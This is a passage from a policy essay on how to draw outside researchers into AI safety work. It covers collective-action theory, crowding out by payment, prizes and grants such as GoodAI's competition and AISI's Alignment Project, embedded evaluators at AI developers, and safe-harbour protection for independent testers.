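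In small groups, the largest member buys only as much of a shared good as it wants for itself, so the group gets less than it would like. The others can then use that good for free, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. Philanthropic funding for AI safety looks somewhat like this because it relies heavily on Coefficient Giving, although Olson warned that his theory was not much use for explaining charities.

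In *Paradox of group size*, the sociologist Pamela Oliver disputes the idea that large groups are bound to fail. She points out that they have more resources and more potential contributors, a view that fits the empirical research better. Her point seems strong for AI safety, because a testing method costs about the same to develop whether ten companies use it or ten thousand. A larger group is more likely to include someone with enough money or enough at stake to pay for that work. A campaign for outside help might therefore do better to look for those few than to appeal to everyone.

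Most other outsiders need what Olson called a selective incentive, which is a reward only for those who do their part or a penalty only for those who don't. The bank's extra charge in the road example is a selective incentive. The incentive works only if it is worth more to each member than what that member has to contribute.

American farm organisations got most of their members this way. Farmers joined to use the cooperatives and insurance companies linked to the organisations, and their dues also paid for lobbying. The National Farmers Organization tried to recruit without such benefits. Olson reported that it struggled to find members and failed to keep produce off the market. He added that success would have counted against his theory.

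Praise and disapproval can also be selective incentives, but Olson expected them to work mainly in groups small enough for members to know one another. A large organization can still use them if it is a federation of small groups. For academics, this suggests using them in departments and small research societies, where a scholar's closest colleagues decide whether work on AI counts as real work.

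In his entry on collective action for *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics* (2008), Olson noted that associations of doctors and lawyers reward members with publications, certification, referrals and insurance. He added that educated and well-placed people have better access to such rewards and usually organise first. If AI safety follows this pattern, accountants and lawyers will organise around it well before the consumers and employees whom experts rate as most exposed.

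### Kinds of reward

The rewards that could fill the gap fall roughly into six kinds. Most can also take the form of a loss for staying out.

| Reward | Gain from taking part | Loss from staying out | Who can provide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | A grant, fee or prize | Losing funds that depend on safety work | Funders, governments, developers |
| Lower risk | Protection from a lawsuit; fewer claims to pay | Liability for harm that a check would have caught | Developers, courts, legislatures |
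| Access | Use of models and internal records | Exclusion from them | Developers, governments |
| Market advantage | A certificate that wins customers | Losing contracts that require one | Customers, standards bodies |
| Membership | A vote, or information that members share | Having no say | Alliances, professional bodies |
| Standing | Promotion, publications, public respect | Criticism from colleagues | Peers, universities, the press |

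Outsiders can value the same reward very differently. Access to a model may persuade a security researcher to work for free, but a newspaper's insurer has no use for it.

*Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War* (Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, 2019) classifies incentives for developers in an AI race as positive or negative, and as coming from peers or institutions. Peers could, for example, share knowledge with teams that follow safety rules. They could also damage the reputation of teams that don't, so that those teams struggle to recruit, or even launch cyber-attacks on them. An institution with a budget, such as the EU, could offer or refuse access to a shared pool of AI tools and knowledge.

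Peers provide incentives out of their own time and money. When a scholar spends a week reviewing a newcomer's AI safety paper, only the scholar loses that time, but everyone who benefits from safer AI shares the gain. Peer incentives can therefore run into the same collective action problem that they are meant to solve. An institution avoids this if it can tax or charge its members, but it takes a lot of money and effort to set up.

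Han and colleagues report that incentives work best if they grow with the merit or the offence, and if they matter much more to the recipient than they cost to provide. In the models they cite, the most efficient policy is "first carrot, then stick", which rewards cooperators until they are common enough and then punishes the rest. For example, if 5 universities out of 100 take part, rewarding those 5 is cheap, but once 95 take part, penalising the other 5 is cheaper than rewarding the 95.

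The second step of that policy is hard to apply to outsiders. A developer that skips safety tests endangers others, which gives a government grounds to punish it, but a psychologist who studies memory instead of AI has done nothing wrong. Penalties make more sense for outsiders who already have a duty, such as an auditor who signs off on a claim without checking it. Most other outsiders will have to be persuaded by rewards alone.

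### When payment backfires

Crowding out occurs when a material incentive weakens a person's moral or personal reasons for doing something. *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2012) introduces the idea with a story from the early 1950s, when the economist Thomas Schelling was a junior member of the US president's staff. Friday meetings often ran late, and nobody objected to resuming them on Saturday morning, because the staff felt that they and their work were important. After the president ordered overtime pay for Saturdays, the Saturday meetings almost vanished.

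Suppose an outsider does safety work unpaid because it costs them £20,000 but gives them satisfaction worth £21,000. If someone offers £3,000 and the offer makes the work feel like an ordinary job, the satisfaction might fall to £15,000. The payment and satisfaction then total £18,000, which is less than the cost, so the outsider stops. An offer of £10,000 would have kept them, because the total would have been £25,000. If crowding out works like this, small payments are the most likely to make people stop.

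The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which followed 10 private day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks in 1998. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres began charging 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child collected more than ten minutes late, on top of a monthly fee of 1,400 shekels. Average late pick-ups per week in those centres rose from 8.0 before the fine to 16.4 while it was in force. The centres dropped the fine after 12 weeks, but late pick-ups did not fall, averaging 18.7 over the last four weeks. In the four centres that never had a fine, the average went from 10.0 to 9.2 to 8.3 over the same three periods.

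Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say they cannot tell from their data which is right. The fine may have turned a teacher's favour into a service that parents felt free to buy. Or parents may have worried that the centre would do something worse, such as expelling the child, and then learned from the fine that it wouldn't. Only the first explanation involves moral motives. The researchers also expected a large enough fine to work.

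Another of their experiments is closer to paying outsiders. They paid people a flat 60 shekels to answer 50 questions from an IQ test, and offered some groups extra money for each correct answer. The group offered a tenth of a shekel per answer did worse than all the others, including the group offered nothing extra.

In *Is a Fine Still a Price*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the day-care situation to people recruited online and asked how they would behave. The fine reduced the lateness people expected of themselves, and their moral view of lateness did not shift in the way the original explanation predicts. This weakens the day-care result but does not overturn it, because people may not know how they would really behave.

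Wider reviews suggest that crowding out occurs but is far from universal. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes surveyed 50 experiments and found that it was common, and that incentives strengthened moral motives less often. They argue that much depends on what people infer from an incentive about whoever set it and about appropriate behaviour, and on whether it makes them feel controlled. Promberger and Marteau (2013), in *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation*, found strong evidence of harm for simple tasks that people were already keen to do. They also found evidence of harm where the parties had a conflict of interest, which is a concern for developers that pay their own testers or auditors.

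Two large, later studies are more reassuring about real payments. *Financial incentives for vaccination do not have negative unintended consequences* (Schneider, Campos-Mercade and colleagues, 2023) followed a Swedish trial that offered about 1,100 randomly chosen people $24 for a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. The offer raised uptake by four percentage points compared with about 3,900 people who were offered nothing. People who had the offer were no less likely to get later doses without payment, to give blood or to feel a moral duty to be vaccinated, and the study was large enough to rule out even fairly small effects. *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior* (Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg, 2025) pooled experiments in which 2,894 farmers and other users of natural resources made conservation decisions. On average, payments increased conservation,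 and after the payments ended people conserved no less than they would have without them.

*Vaccine Incentives Harm Intrinsic Motivation* (2025) reports contrary evidence from an experiment with 513 vaccine-hesitant adults. One in seven were willing to be vaccinated without payment but declined when asked to consider being paid. The Swedish study is stronger evidence because it tracked vaccination records after a real offer, but its participants were not all hesitant, and suspicious people may react differently to money.

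For AI safety, the risk that payment will crowd out the wish to help seems greatest among people who already volunteer, since an accountant who has never thought about AI has no such wish to lose. Yoon and Woolley, in *The Interactive Effect of Incentive Salience and Prosocial Motivation on Prosocial Behavior*, found something similar for charities. In three experiments and a donation campaign among 22,468 alumni, drawing attention to an incentive worked better when people had little wish to help than when they had a strong one. A sensible funder would pay newcomers properly and be careful about offering token sums to volunteers. Status might motivate volunteers better than money. In *Comparing the effects of non-monetary incentives and monetary incentives on prosocial behavior* (2024), students who collected money for charity raised less with a small payment than with none, and raised the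 most with a non-monetary reward.

### Paying for quality

A reward also attracts people whose work is of little use. A payment of £21,000 would bring in the psychologist whether her study improved the odds by 1 in 100,000, did nothing or made them slightly worse. A company may sponsor a flattering study and advertise it as proof of safety. Some work could speed up the development of AI capabilities, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

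None of the evidence on what makes outsiders take part comes from AI safety itself. The closest is a meta-analysis of 40 years of research, *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance*, which found that incentives better predicted how much work people did, while interest in the work itself better predicted its quality. If that carries over, paying for AI safety papers would increase their number more than their quality.

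Careful selection can screen out the less motivated applicants that an incentive attracts. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent*, ran an experiment within a national drive to recruit health workers in Zambia. In some places the advertisements stressed career prospects, which attracted applicants who were less motivated to help others on average. But the strongest of the extra applicants were more talented and just as motivated, and they got the jobs. They did better work, and Ashraf and colleagues found that child malnutrition fell by 25% as a result. On this evidence, the quality of the people a programme accepts is what matters, and it need not fall when the pool of applicants gets worse.

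That requires recruiters who can recognise good applicants. Recruiters for a health service know roughly what a good health worker does, but AI safety funders often have to judge work that nobody has done before. They are also already short of people to vet proposals, and many mediocre applications would worsen that shortage even if the funders rejected them all.

Paying for results avoids some of this work. A tester paid only for flaws that others can reproduce gets nothing for a bad report, and prizes work the same way. But a meta-analysis by Zuzana Irsova and her co-authors found that financial incentives had a tiny effect or none on performance in field experiments, after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Paying for results may therefore do little to make a given tester better. It could still discourage people who expect to fail and spare the funder from paying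 for failed work. It suits the search for software flaws much better than a study of human trust, whose value might take ten years to become clear.

IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities* warns that incentives can draw people away from other valuable work. An engineer who moves from medical devices to AI safety may excel at the new job but leave patients worse off, a loss that neither she nor the funder bears.

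Neither remedy deals well with research that speeds up AI capabilities. A more talented researcher would speed them up more, and a method that makes AI both safer and more powerful would pass most tests of whether it works. Funders have to choose topics as well as people, and they have to ask who else would use the results before they pay for the research.

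## Prizes, grants and public research money

A funder can pay for an outsider's work in advance or reward the result afterwards. With a grant, the funder picks a proposal and pays for the work whether or not it succeeds. With a prize, the funder announces a problem and pays whoever solves it, and everyone else has worked for nothing. On average, someone who competes for a prize can expect to gain

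chance of winning × prize − cost of the work

while someone who applies for a grant can expect

chance of winning × (grant − cost of the work) − cost of applying.

Suppose the psychologist's study of trust in faulty AI systems again costs her £20,000, and she has a 10% chance of winning whether she competes for a prize or applies for a grant. The prize would have to be more than £200,000 to be worth the effort for the money alone. If the grant application takes £500 worth of her time, a grant of just over £25,000 would be enough. Even if the prize were very large, she might be unable to risk £20,000 on a one-in-ten chance. Prizes therefore suit people who have savings, free time or an answer already worked out.

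For the funder, a grant is riskier than a prize. A grant-maker may pay £25,000 for a useless study, while a prize-giver pays nothing for failures. The grant-maker also has to guess who will do good work, but the prize-giver only has to recognise it. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find longitude at sea, and specified the accuracy it wanted but not the method. Isaac Newton, the chief scientific adviser, insisted that only astronomy could provide the answer, but the practical solution was a clock built by John Harrison, a little-known carpenter and clockmaker. The example comes from Jeppesen and Lakhani's *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (2009), a study of modern science prizes.

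### The "Solving the AI Race" prize

GoodAI's competition, which grew out of the Prague and Tokyo workshops, shows how hard it is to run a prize without anything like Parliament's test of accuracy. It ran from 18 January to 18 May 2018 and offered $15,000. According to GoodAI's *Solving the AI Race*, the main aim was to find ways to reduce the risks of the AI race. GoodAI also wanted to start a discussion, raise awareness and collect as many different ideas as possible. Entrants could submit policy proposals, models of the race or plans for doctoral research, with a summary of up to two pages. In total, 194 people from 41 countries registered, and GoodAI received 59 entries.

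There were three prizes of $3,000 and three of $2,000, an average of $254 per entry. An average entrant who put in $1,000 worth of time could expect to lose $746. To break even, they would have needed about a 40% chance of a prize, but only one entry in ten won anything. Most entrants probably took part because the problem interested them or they hoped somebody would notice their work.

GoodAI's staff read all the entries and gave an anonymised shortlist to five judges. According to GoodAI, the judges were its chief executive, Marek Rosa, three academics (Virginia Dignum, Danit Gal and Roman Yampolskiy) and Rodolfo Rosini, a partner at Zeroth.ai. They scored each entry from 0 to 3 on impact, feasibility, novelty, "acceptance" (how likely the actors involved were to agree to the idea) and "integrity" (which included not putting any of those actors at a disadvantage). A proposal to make developers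 pay for the harm they cause could have lost marks on both acceptance and integrity. This is a drawback of letting an AI company set the terms of a prize, even if the company sincerely wants outside help.

The top prizes went to:

- Kesavan Athimoolam, a freelancer trying to build safe general AI based on biology
- Alexey Turchin, who writes about existential risks, and David Denkenberger, a professor of mechanical engineering and an associate of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute
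- Ehrik Aldana, a research fellow at a law school who had been an intern at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute

The runners-up were David Klimek, a business consultant; Gordon Worley, who had made AI risk a priority since the early 2000s; and the pair of Morris Stuttard, a screenwriter with a degree in archaeology, and Anastasia Slabukho. Of these eight people, four already had some connection with research on catastrophic risk and Athimoolam was working on AI itself. Only Klimek, Stuttard and Slabukho look like newcomers, though a typical safety conference that invited the usual people would attract none. Stuttard and Slabukho's idea, a guild of AI engineers, could easily have come from outside the field.

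GoodAI paid out the full $15,000 in the Solving the AI Race round of its General AI Challenge, although the judges decided that no entry offered a complete and robust solution (Rosa, 2018, *Solving the AI Race finalists*). The previous round had no winner but still paid $7,000 to the four best efforts (Rosa, 2017, *Results and Evaluation for Gradual Learning Round of the General AI Challenge*). Paying for the best attempts when no one solves the problem is fairer to entrants because the funder takes on some of their risk, but it means the prize no longer requires a solution.

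Five of the winners then discussed their ideas at a conference in Prague, on a panel with people from Nvidia, the US defence research agency DARPA and a United Nations institute. Yampolskiy also invited them to write for a special issue of a journal, later reprinted as Yampolskiy and Duettmann's *Artificial Superintelligence* (2020). Only one of its ten articles is by prize winners. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green's *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (2019) reworks the winning entry, with an ethicist as third author.

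GoodAI's accounts of the competition don't mention any developer or government adopting a proposal. A panel and a journal article are a decent return on $15,000 if the aim was discussion, but they fall well short of the main aim. Rosa wrote in 2018 that the next round would probably set measurable targets and test how robust the solutions were. His current biography lists his focus as a video game, its software and autonomous agents, including drone swarms.

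### When outsiders win

Jeppesen and Lakhani have much better evidence on whether prizes can draw useful work from outsiders. They studied 166 problems posted on InnoCentive, a website where companies offer cash for solutions to scientific problems. The problems came from 26 firms in 10 countries, and the average prize was about $30,000. In most cases the firm's own scientists had already tried and failed to solve the problem. The firms judged entries without knowing who had sent them, and accepted solutions to 49 of the problems, or just under 30%.

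Of the 993 people who had submitted solutions, 320, including 39 winners, gave complete answers to a survey. They rated how far the problem was from their own expertise, from 1 (inside it) to 7 (outside it). Each step further away raised the chance of winning by 3.3 percentage points, after adjusting for time spent, familiarity with similar problems and who chose to enter. Jeppesen and Lakhani describe this as a change in the odds, but their coefficients fit percentage points much better. Being a woman raised the chance by 23.4 points. They had predicted that women would do better, reasoning that women in science are often kept out of the establishment and so may approach problems differently. They accept that the result could also be because women entered only when they were confident of winning.

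The result about distance is suggestive but not strong. Its statistical significance is borderline, and it weakens further (p = 0.11) after excluding people who worked in teams. The unadjusted correlation between distance and winning is only 0.09, which could easily be chance in a sample of 320. The average distance rating was 2.9, so most entrants were fairly close to their own field. People who felt completely unqualified presumably didn't enter, and Jeppesen and Lakhani expect that beyond some point more distance would make success less likely.

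The study suggests that an open call can find the rare biologist who already has the right tool for a chemistry problem, not that a random biologist is better at chemistry than a chemist. For example, one company could not work out what an abnormality meant for the toxicity of a product, even after consulting specialists. A protein crystallographer, who would not normally see such problems, solved it using methods common in her field. Nearly three-quarters of the winners based their entries at least partly on existing solutions, their own or someone else's. It is practical for such people to enter because much of the work is already done, though winners still spent 112 hours on average, compared with 33 for losers.

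InnoCentive also paid better than GoodAI. About one submission in 22 won, and the typical entrant competed for a prize of around $20,000, so a submission was worth roughly $1,000 on average. Entrants spent an average of 43 hours, which comes to about $23 an hour. If GoodAI's entrants spent as long, they made about $6 an hour.

### Can a funder write the question down?

Jeppesen and Lakhani stress that prizes like these need clear criteria for a solution. InnoCentive's staff helped each company write a two- or three-page statement of its problem, including the tests an answer had to pass. A company that asks for a chemical to stabilise an enzyme can test the entries in its laboratory.

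Many of the most important questions in AI safety have answers that are hard to check. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* includes the question of how to design AI systems that do not attempt dangerous actions. A method for doing this might pass every test on today's models and then fail on a more capable one. GoodAI's judges had an even harder job, because they had to guess whether rival companies and governments would accept a proposal that nobody had put to them.

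Some smaller problems would work as prizes. A funder could ask for the proof of a particular theorem, or for a tool that detects hidden instructions in models the entrants have not seen. But people who know the field have to split the large questions into small ones worth answering. Outsiders may be able to help with this too. Jeppesen and Lakhani suggest that people from other fields sometimes succeed because they see a different problem from the one the company thought it had, and that companies could involve them earlier, when deciding what to ask.

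Funders can also reward good arguments and accept that the judging will be subjective. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) did this on a larger scale than GoodAI when Open Philanthropy ran the AI Worldviews Contest, which had first prizes of $50,000. One winning essay, by Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, used financial markets to argue that investors were not expecting transformative AI within 30 years. Open Philanthropy also gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament on forecasting existential risks. It had already recommended grants of $6.3 million over three years for the institute's future research. The $75,000 prize recognised work that challenged the funder's views, but the institute could not have relied on it to plan three years of research.

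### The Alignment Project

Britain has made the most visible recent attempt to use grants to bring other disciplines into AI safety. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million. Alignment means getting AI systems to act as people intend. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about 7.5% of applications. The grants total £27 million, or about £450,000 per project.

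The application process limits how much work unsuccessful applicants waste. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, a first application consisted mainly of 500 words on the problem, 500 on what the project would deliver and 200 on the budget. Only shortlisted applicants had to write a full proposal, and they had four weeks and an expert's help to do it. Most of the roughly 700 applicants who failed at the first stage probably lost a few days, whereas GoodAI's losing entrants had already written their solutions.

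Other parts of the process are harder on newcomers. In its guidance, AISI welcomes people "just beginning to explore" the subject, but it also asks for up to five earlier pieces of relevant research and says that a team should demonstrate a track record. Applicants needed a university, charity or company behind them, so Athimoolam, the freelancer who won one of GoodAI's top prizes, would have had to find or register one. AISI also pays monthly in arrears, after grantees report on their progress. A university can easily cover a month's wages, but a small charity may struggle, and AISI makes advance payments only in exceptional cases. AISI therefore takes less risk with a grant than it appears to, because it can stop paying if the work stalls.

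Some of the money came from developers, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, which gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that independent teams can pursue ideas that don't fit a developer's plans and that would still matter if today's methods stopped working. It also says that OpenAI's money did not influence the selection process. However, AISI's guidance let each funder score applications by its own criteria, and Anthropic was already a funder at that point. There is no sign that a developer blocked anything, but a researcher whose idea would embarrass a funder might reasonably hesitate to apply.

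The 60 projects cover fields such as mathematics, economics and cognitive science. In one, the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI. This is close to what the Prague group wanted when it asked for game theorists in 2017. Another grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio that is developing an AI system designed to be safe. Because LawZero already works on AI safety, that grant probably did not bring in many people from outside the field.

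AISI has not reported what share of its grantees are new to AI safety. The list of their fields doesn't show this, because an economist may have been studying AI for ten years. AISI could get a rough estimate from the application form, for example by asking whether applicants have ever published on AI safety.

The programme's future is also unclear. In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round that summer. Applications are now closed, and AISI's *The Alignment Project* says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although AISI expects to offer other academic grants. An outsider who spent the spring preparing an application will have to wait and may have to adapt it to a different scheme.

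### Other grant programmes

AISI's first grant scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants, funded research on what AI could do to hospitals, financial markets and other systems that society depends on. This subject suits outsiders because most people who understand hospitals or banks do not work in AI. In *Strengthening AI Resilience*, AISI announced 20 awards of up to £200,000 each. AISI also opened a Challenge Fund in March 2025 for research on AI misuse and security. In *Grants*, it asks applicants to the fund for research that would not otherwise take place. The condition is sensible, since a grant for work that would have happened anyway adds nothing, but applicants have a strong incentive to claim that they meet it.

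The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers grants, computing power and office space in San Francisco and Berlin, and gives priority to people who will work there in person. That could help someone who wants to change career and would benefit from being around others in the field, but it is not much use to a professor in Leeds who wants to spend a day a week on AI safety.

| Programme | Money | Applications and awards | Share new to AI safety |
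|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, 2025–26 | £27 million in total, £50,000 to £1 million each | Over 800 applications, 60 awards | Not reported |
| Systemic Safety Grants | Up to £200,000 each | 20 awards | Not reported |
| Challenge Fund, 2025 | £50,000 to £200,000 each | Not given in AISI's description | Not reported |
| AI for Science & Safety Nodes, 2026 | Grants, offices and computing power | Applications closed on 31 October | Not reported |

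Without the last column, nobody can tell whether these programmes recruit outsiders or mainly support people already in the field. Both can be worthwhile, but the 2017 workshops asked only for the first.

### When a prize speeds up the race

A prize or grant can also pay for progress in AI itself. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, show how this might happen. Their model is an all-pay contest, in which every team pays for its own research but only the winner is rewarded. A team that spends *x* on research, against a rival that spends *y*, builds AGI with probability

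*ax* / (*b* + *x* + *y*)

Here *a* is the team's highest possible chance of winning and *b* is how difficult it finds the research. AGI is worth 1 to whoever builds it, and each unit of research costs *c*. Each team tries to maximize its chance of winning without expecting to lose money. It breaks even when *x* + *y* = *a*/*c* − *b*, so the team with the largest *a*/*c* − *b* can spend so much that its rival would lose money by entering.

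In an invented example, the leading team has *a* = 0.3, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.1, so it spends 2 and has a 20% chance of building AGI. A weaker team with *a* = 0.2, *b* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.1 could afford to spend 1.5 if alone, but it stays out against a rival spending 2.

Now suppose a government offers a second prize, worth half as much as AGI, for an advanced system that falls short of AGI. The same research can win it, and the leader's chance of doing so could be as high as 40%. The leader now breaks even at a spending of 4 instead of 2. Its chance of winning the second prize is 32%, but its chance of building AGI also rises, from 20% to 24%. (Naudé and Dimitri's own formula would give 40%, which is higher than the 30% maximum, because it counts the value of the second prize as part of the chance of AGI.)

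Naudé and Dimitri still recommend second prizes. They expect higher spending to improve research quality and keep out weaker teams, which they think would make AI easier to control. They also acknowledge that making AGI more likely makes public control more urgent. Their case seems weak because the model has only one kind of research spending and doesn't require teams to spend the extra money on safety. A real team might well spend it on reaching AGI sooner.

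The effect can reverse if someone else is better placed to win the second prize. If the weaker team's chance of winning it could be as high as 70%, that team would be willing to spend 5, the leader would stay out, and the chance of AGI would drop to about 18%. A real developer is very unlikely to give up on AGI because of a prize, but the example suggests that a safety prize should reward something that developers are not especially good at and that does little to help them build AGI. GoodAI's prize for ideas about the race met these conditions, but the previous round of its Challenge, on getting AI to learn gradually, did not.

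If the model is right, strong competitors could also scare off the outsiders a prize is meant to attract. If the psychologist knew a developer had put 20 people on the same problem, she would probably not enter. InnoCentive partly avoided this by not telling entrants who else was working on a problem or how many entries had arrived.

Naudé and Dimitri also propose a tax on AGI that would be higher the less friendly the AGI was. In the example, a tax of one third would halve the leader's spending and cut its chance of building AGI from 20% to 15%, and a tax of two thirds would stop the spending altogether. Someone would have to measure how friendly an AGI is, which is even harder than judging GoodAI's entries. Naudé and Dimitri also suggest that governments buy AI research themselves, which would let them specify safety features in the contract and get teams to cooperate. The contract could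 also include paid work for outsiders, such as a study by psychologists of how people would use the system.

### When the funding ends

Most of these incentives are temporary. If a psychologist receives £20,000 for an AI safety study and the money then stops, she is almost £20,000 short for a second study at the same cost. The first grant may make the second study cheaper, since she now has data, contacts and some knowledge of AI. But even if it costs only £12,000, she still needs to find nearly all of that. Meanwhile, she has a gap in her publications on memory or perception, her usual field.

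Short grants are common. Mace AI (2026), a company that pays for a doctoral student in an AI safety laboratory at the University of Virginia, has committed to one academic year with an option to renew, although a doctorate usually takes several years. In *Reflections on my 5 month AI alignment upskilling grant*, a newcomer to AI safety says they would have learned much more slowly without the grant. They worked about 20 hours a week instead of the 25 they had planned. Five months at that pace is around 430 hours, which is enough to learn a good deal but probably not enough to compete for a job with people who have worked on AI for years.

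There is little evidence on how many newcomers stay in AI safety work. The Alignment Project announced its first grants only in February 2026, so it is too early to tell whether its recipients will stay. A journal invited all six of GoodAI's winning entries, and one became an article there. That entry's two original authors had worked on catastrophic risks before the competition.

Losing people matters less if the funder wanted a single answer. Seven out of eight InnoCentive winners won only once, and the companies still got the answers they paid for. But the psychologist's first study of AI is likely to be her worst, because she will spend much of it learning how the systems work. A funder who pays for that year but not the next two has paid most of the cost of training her, and the benefit may go to another funder or to her old field.

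## Access and legal protection for independent testers

Someone able and willing to look for dangerous flaws in an AI system may still decide not to. The developer may deny her the access she needs, close her account, or sue her for testing without permission. If she finds something, she may not know whom to tell, and she may not get paid for the work.

Some of these obstacles are cheap to remove. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a computer scientist uses one company's model for all her research. Each safety test she runs on it carries a 2% chance that the company closes her account, losing her £50,000 worth of work. Her expected loss is £1,000 per test. A funder could offset this by paying her an extra £1,000 per test, but the company could remove most of the risk by promising to leave responsible testers' accounts open.

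### Getting access

Anyone can look for flaws in a released chatbot by using it. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, explain that rigorous testers often need more, which may include the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, the version from before safety training, or a copy that the developer won't change or withdraw during a study. Some companies had programmes that gave researchers deeper access, but applicants without contacts at the company sometimes got no reply. Most outside testing was on OpenAI's popular models and on Meta's Llama models, which people can download and run on their own computers without anyone being able to cut off their access.

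Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed letting universities, public bodies and non-profits decide which independent testers get access to AI systems. The University of Michigan already decides who gets access to some of Meta's social media data. A psychologist who studies trust in faulty AI systems could then apply to a university instead of to a company she might embarrass. The university would be responsible for any misuse, which might make it wary of unusual projects. A company could also refuse to work with universities that employ its critics.

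Access to released models also comes too late to catch some dangers. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Developers use models internally long before releasing them, and much of the risk depends on procedural details that outsiders can't see, such as whether the company monitors every copy it runs.

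### Working inside a developer

In October 2026 Anthropic brought in six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most advanced AI models. They received company equipment, workspace and access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions within set categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into those categories.

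OpenAI followed in November with four outside organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists them as METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside AI models. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the organisations to delay publication. The detailed terms vary, as the three best-documented arrangements show.

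| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Anthropic pledged ongoing access | Four months | Six weeks, with a fuller assessment intended in 2027 |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected safety tests and past transcripts |
| Limits on publishing | Redactions in set categories | Redactions of confidential information; OpenAI must confirm what employees say unless Apollo can establish it independently | Redactions of non-public information; nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

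METR's work at OpenAI covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, in which a model is trained by rewarding good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale objected that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must inform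 OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation, so an employee with bad news is unlikely to volunteer it. OpenAI told NPR that it expects to deepen these arrangements, for which no standards exist yet, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to create it, but agrees that it falls short of Altman's promise.

Access benefits both developers and testers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. An outsider can examine that evidence and publish a conclusion. If developers ever agree to limit the pace of development, outsiders with access could also notice a secret project sooner, as Fudenberg and Koh suggested. Testers get information they could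 not buy. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, only computing power, equipment and a place to work, so access is almost its whole reward.

These agreements exclude nearly everyone else. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and all four of its assessors already specialised in AI. Anthropic also works with Accenture, a consulting firm, which is closer to the kind of newcomer the 2017 workshops were meant to attract. But Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and narrower publication rights than it gives METR. An academic with an ordinary account gains nothing directly from any of these agreements and still has to worry about losing that account.

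### Safe harbour

A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or ban testers who follow stated rules in good faith. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed one because most leading developers' terms of service prohibited the kind of testing that finds serious flaws. The terms are meant to stop misuse, but they also let a company close a researcher's account without giving a reason. The group knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist whose tests had found a "visual plagiarism problem". Suspensions without refunds can cost a tester hundreds of dollars, and opening a new account is hard if the company has blocked the tester's credit card and email address.

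Legal threats were rarer, but they did happen. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI, the company tried to get the case dismissed partly by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model was hacking. A journalist without the newspaper's lawyers might reasonably have decided not to do such research.

The proposal has a legal part and a technical part. In the legal part, a developer promises not to sue or threaten anyone who does good-faith research under its published rules. It treats the research as authorised under US computer-crime law and waives any terms of use that would forbid it. If someone else sues the researcher, the developer says that the researcher acted in good faith.

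The technical part protects the tester's account. The developer makes all reasonable efforts not to penalise the account, and does not restrict research because it goes against the company's interests. The developer also lets the tester appeal, and restores the account if it finds that it has punished honest research.

In return, testers examine only the systems the rules cover, avoid harming users, and delete any private data they come across. They report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

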